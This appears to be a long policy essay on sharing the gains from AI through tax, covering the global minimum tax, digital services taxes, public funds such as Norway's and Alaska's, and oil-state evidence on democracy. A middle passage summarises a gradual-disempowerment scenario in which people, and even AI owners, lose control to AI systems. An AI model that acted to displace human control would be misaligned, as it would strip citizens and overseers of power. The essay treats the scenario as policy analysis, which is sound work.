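Much of the revenue from the 15 per cent minimum tax goes to the places where companies already booked their profits. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027, or roughly €900 per resident, and €3 billion a year in the longer term. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. The minimum tax makes AI companies pay more in total, but it doesn't give the money to the countries where AI displaces workers.

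### The American exemption

The Trump administration demanded an exemption from the global minimum tax for US companies and got it on January 5, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*, 2026). Other governments had reason to give way because Congress had come close in 2025 to passing an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. Congress dropped that tax only after the G7 group of rich democracies accepted the exemption in principle.

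For financial years starting in 2026 or later, foreign governments can no longer charge a US-based group top-up tax on profits it books in a third country. The group still owes any top-up tax that the low-tax country itself charges (EY, 2026). If Ireland charges 15 per cent, an American AI company pays that on its profits there. If the company books profits in a country that charges 5 per cent and has no top-up tax, Germany can't collect the remaining 10 percentage points.

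The official reason for the exemption is that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. But its tax on foreign profits lets a company average its tax rates across countries. A company that pays 5 per cent on $100 million of profit in one country and 25 per cent on $100 million in another has paid 15 per cent overall. The international rules look at each country separately, so they would require another $10 million in tax on the profit from the first country.

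Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer the deal to abandoning the tax. They work for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, so their support for a compromise that favours American multinationals carries some weight. The system now depends heavily on low-tax countries choosing to charge the top-up tax. They have good reason to charge it because they keep the revenue, but they could hand much of it back as subsidies. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes new protection for tax incentives tied to real activity. Countries may therefore compete for data centres with incentives rather than for profits with low rates. That would at least bring some construction work, but it would still cost taxpayers money.

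### Threats over digital services taxes

More than a dozen countries have tried another way to tax foreign technology companies, called a digital services tax. It takes a few per cent of the revenue a company earns from a country's users, usually from online advertising, marketplaces and social media. A company can't avoid it by booking its profits elsewhere, but the tax doesn't depend on how profitable the company is. At a rate of 3 per cent, it takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent margin and the entire profit of one with a 3 per cent margin. Most existing versions would not cover AI subscriptions unless legislatures widened them.

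The companies that pay digital services taxes are mostly American, and the US government has responded with trade threats. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its tax the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. A year later, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, even if it had a trade deal with the United States. About half of the European countries in the OECD had proposed, announced or introduced one, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Trump made the threat a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the EU did not back down, according to Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

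The threat works because far more money is at risk in exports than in tax revenue. Britain's 2 per cent tax raises about £800 million a year, while British companies sell the United States roughly £60 billion of goods. Losing even 2 per cent of those sales would reduce exports by about £1.2 billion, more than the tax raises, although not all of that would be a loss to the economy.

Trump's power to carry out the threat is more limited than he suggests. The Supreme Court's ruling in February removed the emergency law he had used for his broadest tariffs, and tariffs under the law he turned to next can last only 150 days, as Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) points out. But governments would be unwise to treat the June threat as a bluff, because the US can still retaliate by a slower route, after investigating a country's trade practices.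 In July Trump announced such an investigation into the EU's fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. In November USTR (2026), the US trade office, concluded similar investigations of manufacturing in 14 economies and proposed action against them.

A global agreement would be safer than separate national taxes, but years of talks have failed to produce one. Governments have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

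### A country that buys its AI from abroad

Most countries will use AI that foreigners own. Growiec and colleagues allow for this in their equation for the income that a country's residents have left after tax:

*Inc* = (1 − *τ*ₖ)(1 − *ζ*ₖ)*rK* + (1 − *τ*ₕ)*wH* + (1 − *τ*ₐ)(1 − *ζ*ₐ)*pA* + *T*

Residents receive income from physical capital (*K*), human work (*H*) and AI (*A*), at the prices *r*, *w* and *p*. Each *τ* is a tax rate, and *T* is what the government pays out to residents. The two *ζ* terms are the shares of capital and AI that foreigners own. If *ζ*ₐ is 0.9, then 90 per cent of what the country pays for AI goes abroad.

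Foreign ownership can make a country look more equal, because the richest owners live somewhere else. Growiec and colleagues warn that this comes with lower total income, so a government that watched only its inequality statistics could miss the problem. The equation also leaves out income from assets that residents own abroad and tax collected on the foreigners' share, both of which matter for policy. A government that collected this tax could use it to raise *T*.

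To see what the choices look like, take an invented country with a GDP of $1 trillion that spends $100 billion a year on AI services, $90 billion of it with foreign companies. All suppliers make a profit of 30 per cent, so the foreign ones earn $27 billion there and the domestic ones earn $3 billion. The government considers three policies:

- **A profit tax of 25 per cent.** If every supplier booked its profits locally, this would raise $7.5 billion. If foreign suppliers book only a tenth of theirs locally, it raises $1.4 billion.
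- **A VAT of 20 per cent on final use.** Consumers buy $40 billion of the services directly and businesses buy the rest. Businesses can reclaim the tax, so it raises $8 billion.
- **A public stake in AI companies.** The government borrows $60 billion at 3 per cent and buys shares around the world that pay 4 per cent in dividends. It receives $2.4 billion and pays $1.8 billion in interest, which leaves $0.6 billion.

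The table shows what happens if AI spending, profits and dividends all grow fivefold, or all halve.

| Yearly revenue, $ billion | At first | After growing fivefold | After halving | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax, with most foreign profits shifted | 1.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | Owners of AI companies |
| Profit tax, with no profits shifted | 7.5 | 37.5 | 3.8 | Owners of AI companies |
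| VAT on final use | 8.0 | 40.0 | 4.0 | Residents |
| Public stake, after interest | 0.6 | 10.2 | −0.6 | Taxpayers at first, other shareholders never |

VAT raises the most money, and companies can't avoid it by moving their profits. But consumers probably pay most of it through higher prices, so it mainly moves money between residents and recovers little of the $27 billion in profit that leaves the country.

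The public stake brings some of that profit back. But the fund would need $675 billion, more than two-thirds of the country's GDP, to receive $27 billion a year at the same dividend rate. The fivefold case is also optimistic, because share prices may already reflect much of the expected growth. A stake is worth having as insurance against an AI boom abroad, but VAT is the better source of revenue for the next few years. A profit tax depends almost entirely on whether governments can agree to stop profit shifting.

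The country can still benefit from buying its AI abroad, as most countries do from importing cars and medicines. If the $100 billion of AI services saves residents $150 billion in other costs, the country gains $50 billion a year, wherever the suppliers' profits go. The danger is greater if a few suppliers can raise their prices until they take most of the saving, or if the people who lose their jobs are not the ones who save money.

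### The argument from rivalry

Politicians in many countries argue that strict rules or high taxes at home would give a rival country the lead in AI. The argument is strongest against measures that slow the development of AI itself, such as a heavy tax on computing power. If a country's companies lead by a few months, a rule that delays every new model by three months could erase much of that lead.

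Competition with China is a much weaker argument against most ways of sharing the gains from AI than against slowing its development. A VAT applies equally to a model trained in California and one trained in Shanghai, so a company can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. Wage insurance doesn't slow AI development. A tax on profits does so only if it discourages investment or leaves companies with too little money to invest. A minister who cites competition with China to oppose help for displaced workers needs to explain how that help would slow development at home.

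Rivalry can still make governments reluctant to tax AI companies. Wang points out that a few large technology companies control the infrastructure governments need for their national AI strategies, so governments often become their partners. Countries with young AI industries instead offer foreign companies market access in return for investment and technology. Either way, governments have to bargain with companies they would like to tax.

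### Who controls the computing power

Few countries could quickly replace their foreign suppliers of AI chips and computing power. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of their combined performance was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, though the survey covered only a fraction of the world's total. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

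The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it can often control sales by foreign companies too, because they use American technology. These controls can also limit friendly countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip purchases by most of the world, including Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration scrapped it four months later, so a government planning a national computing centre would have faced two opposite American policies in that time.

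Access to finished models is no more secure. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026, foreign customers had no say in the decision. In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and that it exempts technology already released as open source. A country that has downloaded a Chinese open model can therefore keep using it, but can't be sure it will be able to get later ones.

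The two governments have also begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

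If the talks led to limits that both sides could check, politicians would find it harder to reject rules at home by pointing to the AI race. So far the talks have produced too little for that. The announced commitments concern safety and military use, not taxes or jobs, and the countries that buy AI from both sides did not take part.

### Taxing where the customers are

Sales to a country's residents are easier to tax than profits, because companies can shift profits abroad more easily than they can move their customers. About 100 countries already make foreign suppliers charge VAT on digital services sold to their residents. Trump has complained about VAT too, but it is harder to attack as discrimination, since domestic companies charge it at the same rate.

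Governments could tax profits in a similar way, by dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries according to where it makes its sales. Many US states already do this with profits earned across the country. Suppose an AI company earns $30 billion in profit worldwide and makes 3 per cent of its sales in one country. That country could tax $900 million of the profit, and at 25 per cent it would collect $225 million, wherever the company kept the rights to its model.

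The OECD's earlier plan would have shared out much less of the profit. It would have excluded profits up to 10 per cent of revenue and divided only a quarter of the rest among countries according to sales. In the same example, the country could have taxed $150 million of profit and collected $37.5 million. Even this plan stalled, mainly because it needed American approval. A country could adopt the broader method alone, but the company's home government would probably object that the country was taxing profits earned elsewhere, and might retaliate.

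### Do European rules spread?

The EU has sometimes regulated foreign companies beyond its borders. Many companies applied its 2018 data protection law to customers worldwide because that was simpler than running separate systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect depends on a market too large to abandon, regulators able to enforce the rules, and products that are expensive to adapt to each country.

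European rules on training spread to other countries fairly easily, because few companies would train a second leading model just for Europe. Several large American developers signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. Rules on how people use AI spread less easily, since a company can switch off a feature in one region. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back AI products from Europe and blamed its regulations.

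The effect also weakens if the EU backs away from enforcing its rules. Its decision to postpone the rules for high-risk uses and American pressure over its fines give companies a reason to wait before changing their products. Even complete success would spread only safeguards. If a company adopts European safety tests worldwide, a worker in Brazil may get a safer product, but no money to replace lost wages.

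### Buying and building together

Countries without leading AI companies could bargain better as a group. In 2020 the EU bought Covid-19 vaccines on behalf of all its members. Small countries got the same terms as Germany, although the negotiations were slow and deliveries started later than in Britain. A similar group could buy AI services for hospitals, schools and tax offices. It could demand lower prices, notice before a model is withdrawn, and the right to move data to another supplier. Ten governments that each spend $2 billion a year could together offer $20 billion a year, enough to matter even to a very large company. They would lose much of that advantage if any member could leave for a better private deal.

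Public computing gives such a group an alternative if talks fail. European countries already share supercomputers through a joint programme, and Swiss universities used a public machine to train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025. The European Commission also plans to raise €20 billion for up to five centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The four largest American cloud and internet companies together invested more than €20 billion in an average month of 2025, so Europe can't expect to match the best American models on this budget. A more realistic aim is to run good open models for public services and keep those services working if a foreign supplier cuts them off.

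Most of the data centres would still use American chips. The middle powers have more leverage where other countries depend on them, as with Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, but threatening to withhold these could hurt their own exporters.

### Open economies with large governments

In *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), Rodrik compared more than 100 countries and found that governments tended to be larger where trade was larger relative to GDP. The golden straitjacket suggests the opposite, that countries that trade a lot should have small governments. Rodrik argues that trade exposes people to shocks from abroad and public spending protects them. The link was strongest in countries whose export and import prices swung the most.

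Later researchers questioned the cause. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued that small countries both trade more and spend more per person on basic government, so country size could explain the pattern. Rati Ram followed countries over time and found that country size did not explain it. Michael Benarroch and Manish Pandey found no sign that more openness came before larger government. Rodrik's insurance explanation is therefore unproven, but none of this work suggests that trade forces governments to shrink. In Denmark, exports equal more than half of GDP, and government spending equals nearly half.

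Denmark pays for its welfare state mainly by taxing wages and spending, which stay in the country even when companies move their profits abroad. If AI reduced the share of income that goes to wages, Denmark would have to rely more on VAT or find a way to tax those profits.

### What different countries can do

The United States can do more alone than any other democracy. It can tax most of the owners, engineers and data centres of its AI companies, and its law makes it difficult for a company to escape tax by moving its headquarters abroad on paper. The FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) finds that major American companies often pay more tax in other countries than at home, and attributes this to tax breaks that Congress granted them. Congress could repeal these tax breaks, since foreign pressure didn't force it to grant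 them. China can also tax its leading AI companies, but its citizens can't vote for a government that would share more of the gains.

Rich countries without leading AI companies, such as Germany, Japan and Canada, can pay for substantial help through VAT and taxes on wages. They also have savings to invest in AI companies abroad. Norway's public fund, which owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, already receives part of American AI profits. These countries are weakest where they depend on someone else's decisions, such as whether to supply them with chips or put a tariff on their cars, and they gain the most from acting together.

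Poor countries face a harder problem because the losses may fall on them while the gains go elsewhere. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, which brings in nearly $40 billion a year. If an American bank replaces its Filipino call centre with AI, the bank's owners and customers get the savings. The Philippine government loses tax revenue and has no local winner to tax instead. In June 2025 it began charging 12 per cent VAT on foreign digital services and expected to raise about $350 million a year. If AI cut the outsourcing industry's revenue by a tenth, the loss would be more than ten times that amount.

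Many poor countries also collect too little tax to insure workers on a large scale, and they borrow at interest rates that would make a public stake in AI companies a bad investment. Their best hope of a larger share of the gains from AI is a change in the rules on which countries may tax cross-border services. United Nations members are negotiating a tax convention with a protocol on this subject, due in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. If AI eventually did nearly all work, national taxes would not be enough for countries that own almost no AI. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that the world would then need a global basic income. No existing institution could collect the money for one, and voters in rich countries have rarely agreed to give even 1 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

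## Would citizens keep the leverage that makes governments share?

Voters in established democracies would probably keep enough power to make governments share the gains from AI, as long as elections stay free and officials obey the results. But AI could weaken the pressures that keep elections meaningful. Governments have needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and people have used that need to bargain. Countries that live off oil are the closest test, because they need their citizens' taxes less. Their record is more reassuring for countries that were democratic before the oil money arrived.

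### From being needed to being ignored

The argument starts from the claim that governments have served majorities partly because they needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states relied on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Fear of revolt also gave Britain's rulers a reason to extend the vote in 1832. According to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), governments also served majorities because liberal ideas spread and richer societies could afford to help the poor.

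The next claim is that advanced AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' work. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced taxes on wages, a government would no longer lose revenue by neglecting schools. Strikes would also give people less leverage. If half of all workers went on strike for a month and output fell in proportion, the country would lose about 4 per cent of its yearly output. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, the same strike would reduce yearly output by about 0.4 per cent. A few workers, such as the electricians who keep data centres running, might gain power, but they would probably bargain for themselves, as the American dockworkers did.

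The last claim, that voting alone may not protect people, is the hardest to defend, because a government that ignores most voters should lose the next election. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but have less effect on what governments do. Politicians would rely on AI for advice, laws could become too complicated for citizens to follow, and the state could stop protests before they began. A government could also take rights away more easily, since the people who lost them would have little to withhold in response.

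### How the two versions differ

In Kulveit and colleagues' version, people lose control without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and individuals hand decisions to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, and those who refuse fall behind. As people lose control of the economy, the state or culture, it becomes harder for them to keep control of the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to lobby against limits on AI. Eventually even the owners of AI could lose influence to their systems, and in the worst case people could no longer afford the land and energy they need to live. Growiec and colleagues treat income that goes to autonomous AI like income that goes to foreign owners, because residents receive neither.

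Drago and Laine worry more about powerful people. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in everyone else, much as some oil-rich governments have neglected their citizens. Economists call the oil problem the "resource curse", the source of Drago and Laine's title.

The two versions lead to different remedies. Drago and Laine want technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, AI that individuals control, and stronger democratic institutions. Spreading ownership of AI would address much of the problem they describe. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on the state to redistribute, because citizens who used to finance the government would come to depend on it for their income. They expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it. They also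 say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is more plausible for AI's capabilities, which are improving quickly, than for its use. People who notice that they are losing influence can try to stop the process while they still have some, as residents have tried to stop data centres. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if people don't notice or would lose a lot by resisting. The second seems more likely, because a country that limits AI could fall behind its rivals.

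### What oil has done to governments

A "rentier state" is a country that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Its government can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and subsidies, and people who pay little tax may demand less in return. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. Dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to.

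Oil's effect on existing democracies is less clear. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes them more stable, and others find no such benefit. A third group suggests that oil helps rich democracies with strong institutions but harms poorer or weaker ones.

Ross also describes an experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A treatment that involved taxation led villagers to monitor officials more, while one that involved a windfall did not. This supports the idea that a government funded by AI profits would face less scrutiny, although monitoring village officials is very different from controlling a national government.

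Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea of an oil curse. Countries with oil differ from others in many ways, which can make a simple comparison misleading, so Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with dictatorship, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

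Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which begin in 1800, and concluded that both sides were partly right. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person a year, at 2007 prices, so most of the data could provide little evidence about oil's effects. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s, but after 1980, countries below that threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo studied 53 resource-reliant countries and saw that most became more democratic, but did not compare them with countries that lacked resources, which had moved further toward democracy.

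Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers suddenly had large incomes that did not depend on taxpayers.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern may come from a small group of countries. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

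If Andersen and Ross are right, a government that successfully taxes AI companies' profits becomes more like one that has nationalised its oil, because it depends less on ordinary taxpayers. If it leaves the profits with the companies, it still needs those taxpayers, but most people get less and the companies have more money to spend on politics. This is a reason to give citizens a direct claim on some of the profits, so that less of the money depends on ministers' goodwill.

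### Why it matters that democracy came first

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) estimates oil's effect on democracy separately for 12 countries instead of as one average. The starting point is the peak in oil discoveries, after which new finds become rarer and rulers may fight harder to keep what is left. The paper compares each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the peak. Any later gap between the two is the estimate of oil's effect.

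India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. All the others except Gabon became less democratic than their synthetic controls. On average, the level of democracy in countries that passed the peak was 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Twelve countries are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits Ross's finding that oil does more to preserve dictatorships than to create them. Existing democracies can still fail, as Venezuela's did after decades of support from oil money.

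For citizens of dictatorships, the threat of revolt may matter more than votes. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea the infant death rate fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share more when they fear rebellion. If AI makes rebellion hopeless, rulers lose that reason to share.

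Rich democracies would therefore be in the safer position, because they would have elections, courts and a free press before advanced AI arrives. But AI might reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its schools, police and army, and most of the economy outside the oil fields. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all of these workers.

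Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the company share rose towards those levels, they would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is also their main example of a country that escaped the curse, so the share is a poor warning sign without some measure of whether elections still change policy.

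### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway and Alaska already had elected governments when they discovered large oil fields in the late 1960s. Both saved part of the oil money, but they chose nearly opposite ways of sharing it.

| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| How the fund began | Parliament passed a law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996 | Voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 |
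| What goes in | The government's net income from oil and gas | At least a quarter of oil royalties and similar payments |
| What people get | Public services, but no individual payment | A yearly payment since 1982, as well as services |
| What protects the savings | Ordinary law and agreement among the main parties | The state constitution |
| What protects the payout | A guideline to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year | A formula in state law that legislators no longer follow |

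Norway collects oil money through high taxes on oil companies and the state's shares in the industry. It puts the money in a fund that invests only abroad, which keeps the money from pushing up prices and wages at home. The fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per person. Spending 3 per cent of that would provide about $51 billion a year, or roughly $9,000 per resident, for hospitals, pensions and other services.

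Little in Norwegian law prevents a future parliament from spending the whole fund. The 3 per cent guideline is a political agreement, and governments have gone above it in bad years. Voters, parties and a competent civil service protect the fund, and Norway had all three before it found oil. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy Norway. Norway also kept high taxes on wages and spending, so its citizens still finance most of the state and have reason to watch what it does.

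Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million in 1969 and spent most of the money before setting up its fund. The state constitution bars legislators from spending the fund's principal, but not its earnings. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and in 1982 it paid every eligible resident $1,000. Under the formula that followed, residents shared roughly a tenth of the fund's income over the previous five years.

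The formula lasted until oil revenue collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Legislators have since abandoned the formula, which many of them consider unaffordable, according to Fortune (2025). Juneau Empire reports that the size of the payment has been a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016.

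In 2024, for example, legislators spent a quarter of what they drew from the fund on the dividend and added an energy payment on top of it, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024). In 2025 they wrote a $1,000 dividend directly into the budget, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much.

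For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,650 under the old formula, which would have left a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, according to the Juneau Independent. The final amount was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

A family of four therefore received $4,800 instead of about $14,600. The $9,800 difference is almost a quarter of a $40,000 income but about 2.5 per cent of a $400,000 income. An income tax, which Alaska still doesn't have, would have put more of the burden on the richer family.

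These cuts don't prove that Alaskans have lost control of their government. News From The States (2026) reports that Republicans in the House minority wanted the full dividend, while the majority coalition put more money into state services. Voters elected both groups, and many families value schools more than a bigger payment. But Dunleavy won election in 2018 after promising full dividends and never persuaded legislators to restore the formula permanently. Legislators can easily cut even a payment that reaches nearly everyone when they can spend the money on something else without a special majority.

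### Pensioners, tax law and abundance

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. Retired Americans vote at much higher rates than the young, and politicians of both parties hesitate to cut Social Security. If AI left most people out of work and reliant on government payments, they would be an even larger group with a common interest in keeping those payments generous.

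Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack, though. They can say that they paid for their pensions, and many have homes and savings. Workers also expect to retire one day, so they have a reason to protect pensions. A 25-year-old who has never found a job can't point to past contributions, and the owners of AI don't expect to need a basic income. Unemployment can also make people withdraw from public life, as sociologists saw in the 1930s in Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its only factory. The comparison still favours the optimists, because it shows that governments can fear the votes of people whose labour they don't need.

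Voters would also keep legal control of taxation. A company that earned trillions of dollars would still owe whatever tax the legislature set, as long as courts and officials enforced the law and the company couldn't shift its profits abroad.

The owners could accept the tax and focus on whether payments grow with the economy, which is less visible. A basic income that started at 10 per cent of national income and rose only with prices would fall to about 3 per cent after 20 years of 6 per cent real growth, even if nobody voted to cut it.

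Growiec and colleagues want a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. Owners would have a strong reason to resist this rule, because they would have to pass a law to stop the increases, whereas without it they could stop each increase by blocking a new law at any one step. Congress last raised the federal minimum wage in 2009, while Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. However, Alaska's formula linked payments to the fund's income but did not guarantee them, so an ordinary law offers only limited protection.

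The third reply is that sharing becomes cheap in a very rich economy. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about a tenth of GDP today, but only a fiftieth if the economy grew fivefold. Rich people would give up little and might gladly pay for a peaceful country.

Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor rivalry between countries stops at a particular level of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could compete with people for energy, land and raw materials, so necessities might become more expensive even as most goods became cheaper. Foreign aid also shows that governments don't share just because they can afford to. Rich countries could easily give more, but the people who would benefit can't vote there. The same countries spend a large share of national income on their own citizens. This suggests that votes matter more than the cost of sharing, which is reassuring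 only if elections keep working.

### Persuasion, surveillance and force

AI could weaken elections by changing how people vote. Companies already use tests and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will find and exploit weaknesses in human judgement more efficiently, but they don't measure how many votes it could change.

Even very persuasive AI would not automatically give one side control of elections. A campaign would have to get voters to discuss politics with the AI, and its opponents could use AI too. If one voter in 20 had such a conversation and a fifth of those voters changed sides, only 1 per cent of all votes would move, though that could decide a close election.

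The risk would be greater if one company or government controlled the assistant that most people used for news and advice. The controller could quietly use the assistant to favour one side for years, and that side's opponents could not reply on equal terms.

Surveillance may be a bigger threat than persuasion, because it can stop people from organising at all. Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. Weather that usually encourages protests then had less effect in places that had bought more of it. Drago and Laine expect much stronger AI to expose nearly every serious threat to a ruler, citing Bullock and colleagues' idea of a despotic Leviathan. The Chinese evidence suggests that surveillance helps governments prevent protest, but not that AI would expose nearly every threat. It also comes from a country where courts and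 newspapers can do little to restrain the police.

Force matters most if a government loses an election and refuses to leave, or tries to shut down the legislature. It then needs soldiers and police to obey. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but lawmakers still voted against the decree. Commanders later testified that the president had ordered them to drag lawmakers out, and that they had not done it. Autonomous drones would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful ones.

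AI therefore seems more likely to weaken elections by making it easier for governments to ignore the result than by changing how people vote. Democracies would have some warning, because a government would first have to buy the AI systems, remove legal limits on them and replace the people who might refuse orders.

### Which protections have to come early

Protections that citizens might need against a future government are the most urgent, because citizens can win them more easily while the government still needs their work and taxes. Tax rates and payments can change later if elections still work, but a legislature that has lost control of the police can't easily vote to get it back.

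Governments should therefore set rules on the use of force first. They could require human officers to command and carry out any armed operation against their own citizens, and let courts and legislators inspect the AI systems that police and soldiers use. A separate law could bar security agencies from searching benefit records to find critics. These rules would cause little disruption now, because few governments depend on such systems at home. They would be harder to introduce once an agency had replaced most of its staff with AI and argued that it could not manage without it.

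Citizens also need a firm claim on income from AI before its owners become much richer and better able to resist. Alaska protected its fund's savings but let politicians decide how much to pay citizens. A stronger guarantee would put the public's share of the fund's yearly payout in the constitution, or give each citizen an account that the government could not take back. The rule should set a share rather than a fixed sum, because a share of a cautious yearly withdrawal would fall when the fund did badly. Alaska's old formula could require larger payments than the state could afford alongside its other spending. Constitutions are hard to amend, though, so a bad rule could last for decades.

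Governments should be careful about removing ordinary people from the tax system altogether. Low earners might welcome it, and a wage tax will raise less if AI takes over much of their work. But Norway's experience and Paler's experiment suggest that people are more attentive to a government they help to finance. A consumption tax shown clearly on receipts could preserve some of that attention.

Some protections would work only if several countries adopted them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least say. An international agreement on autonomous weapons or on AI's role in policing would reduce the pressure on countries to drop such limits in order to compete. Governments have more reason to sign one before they know which of them would gain the most from breaking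 it.
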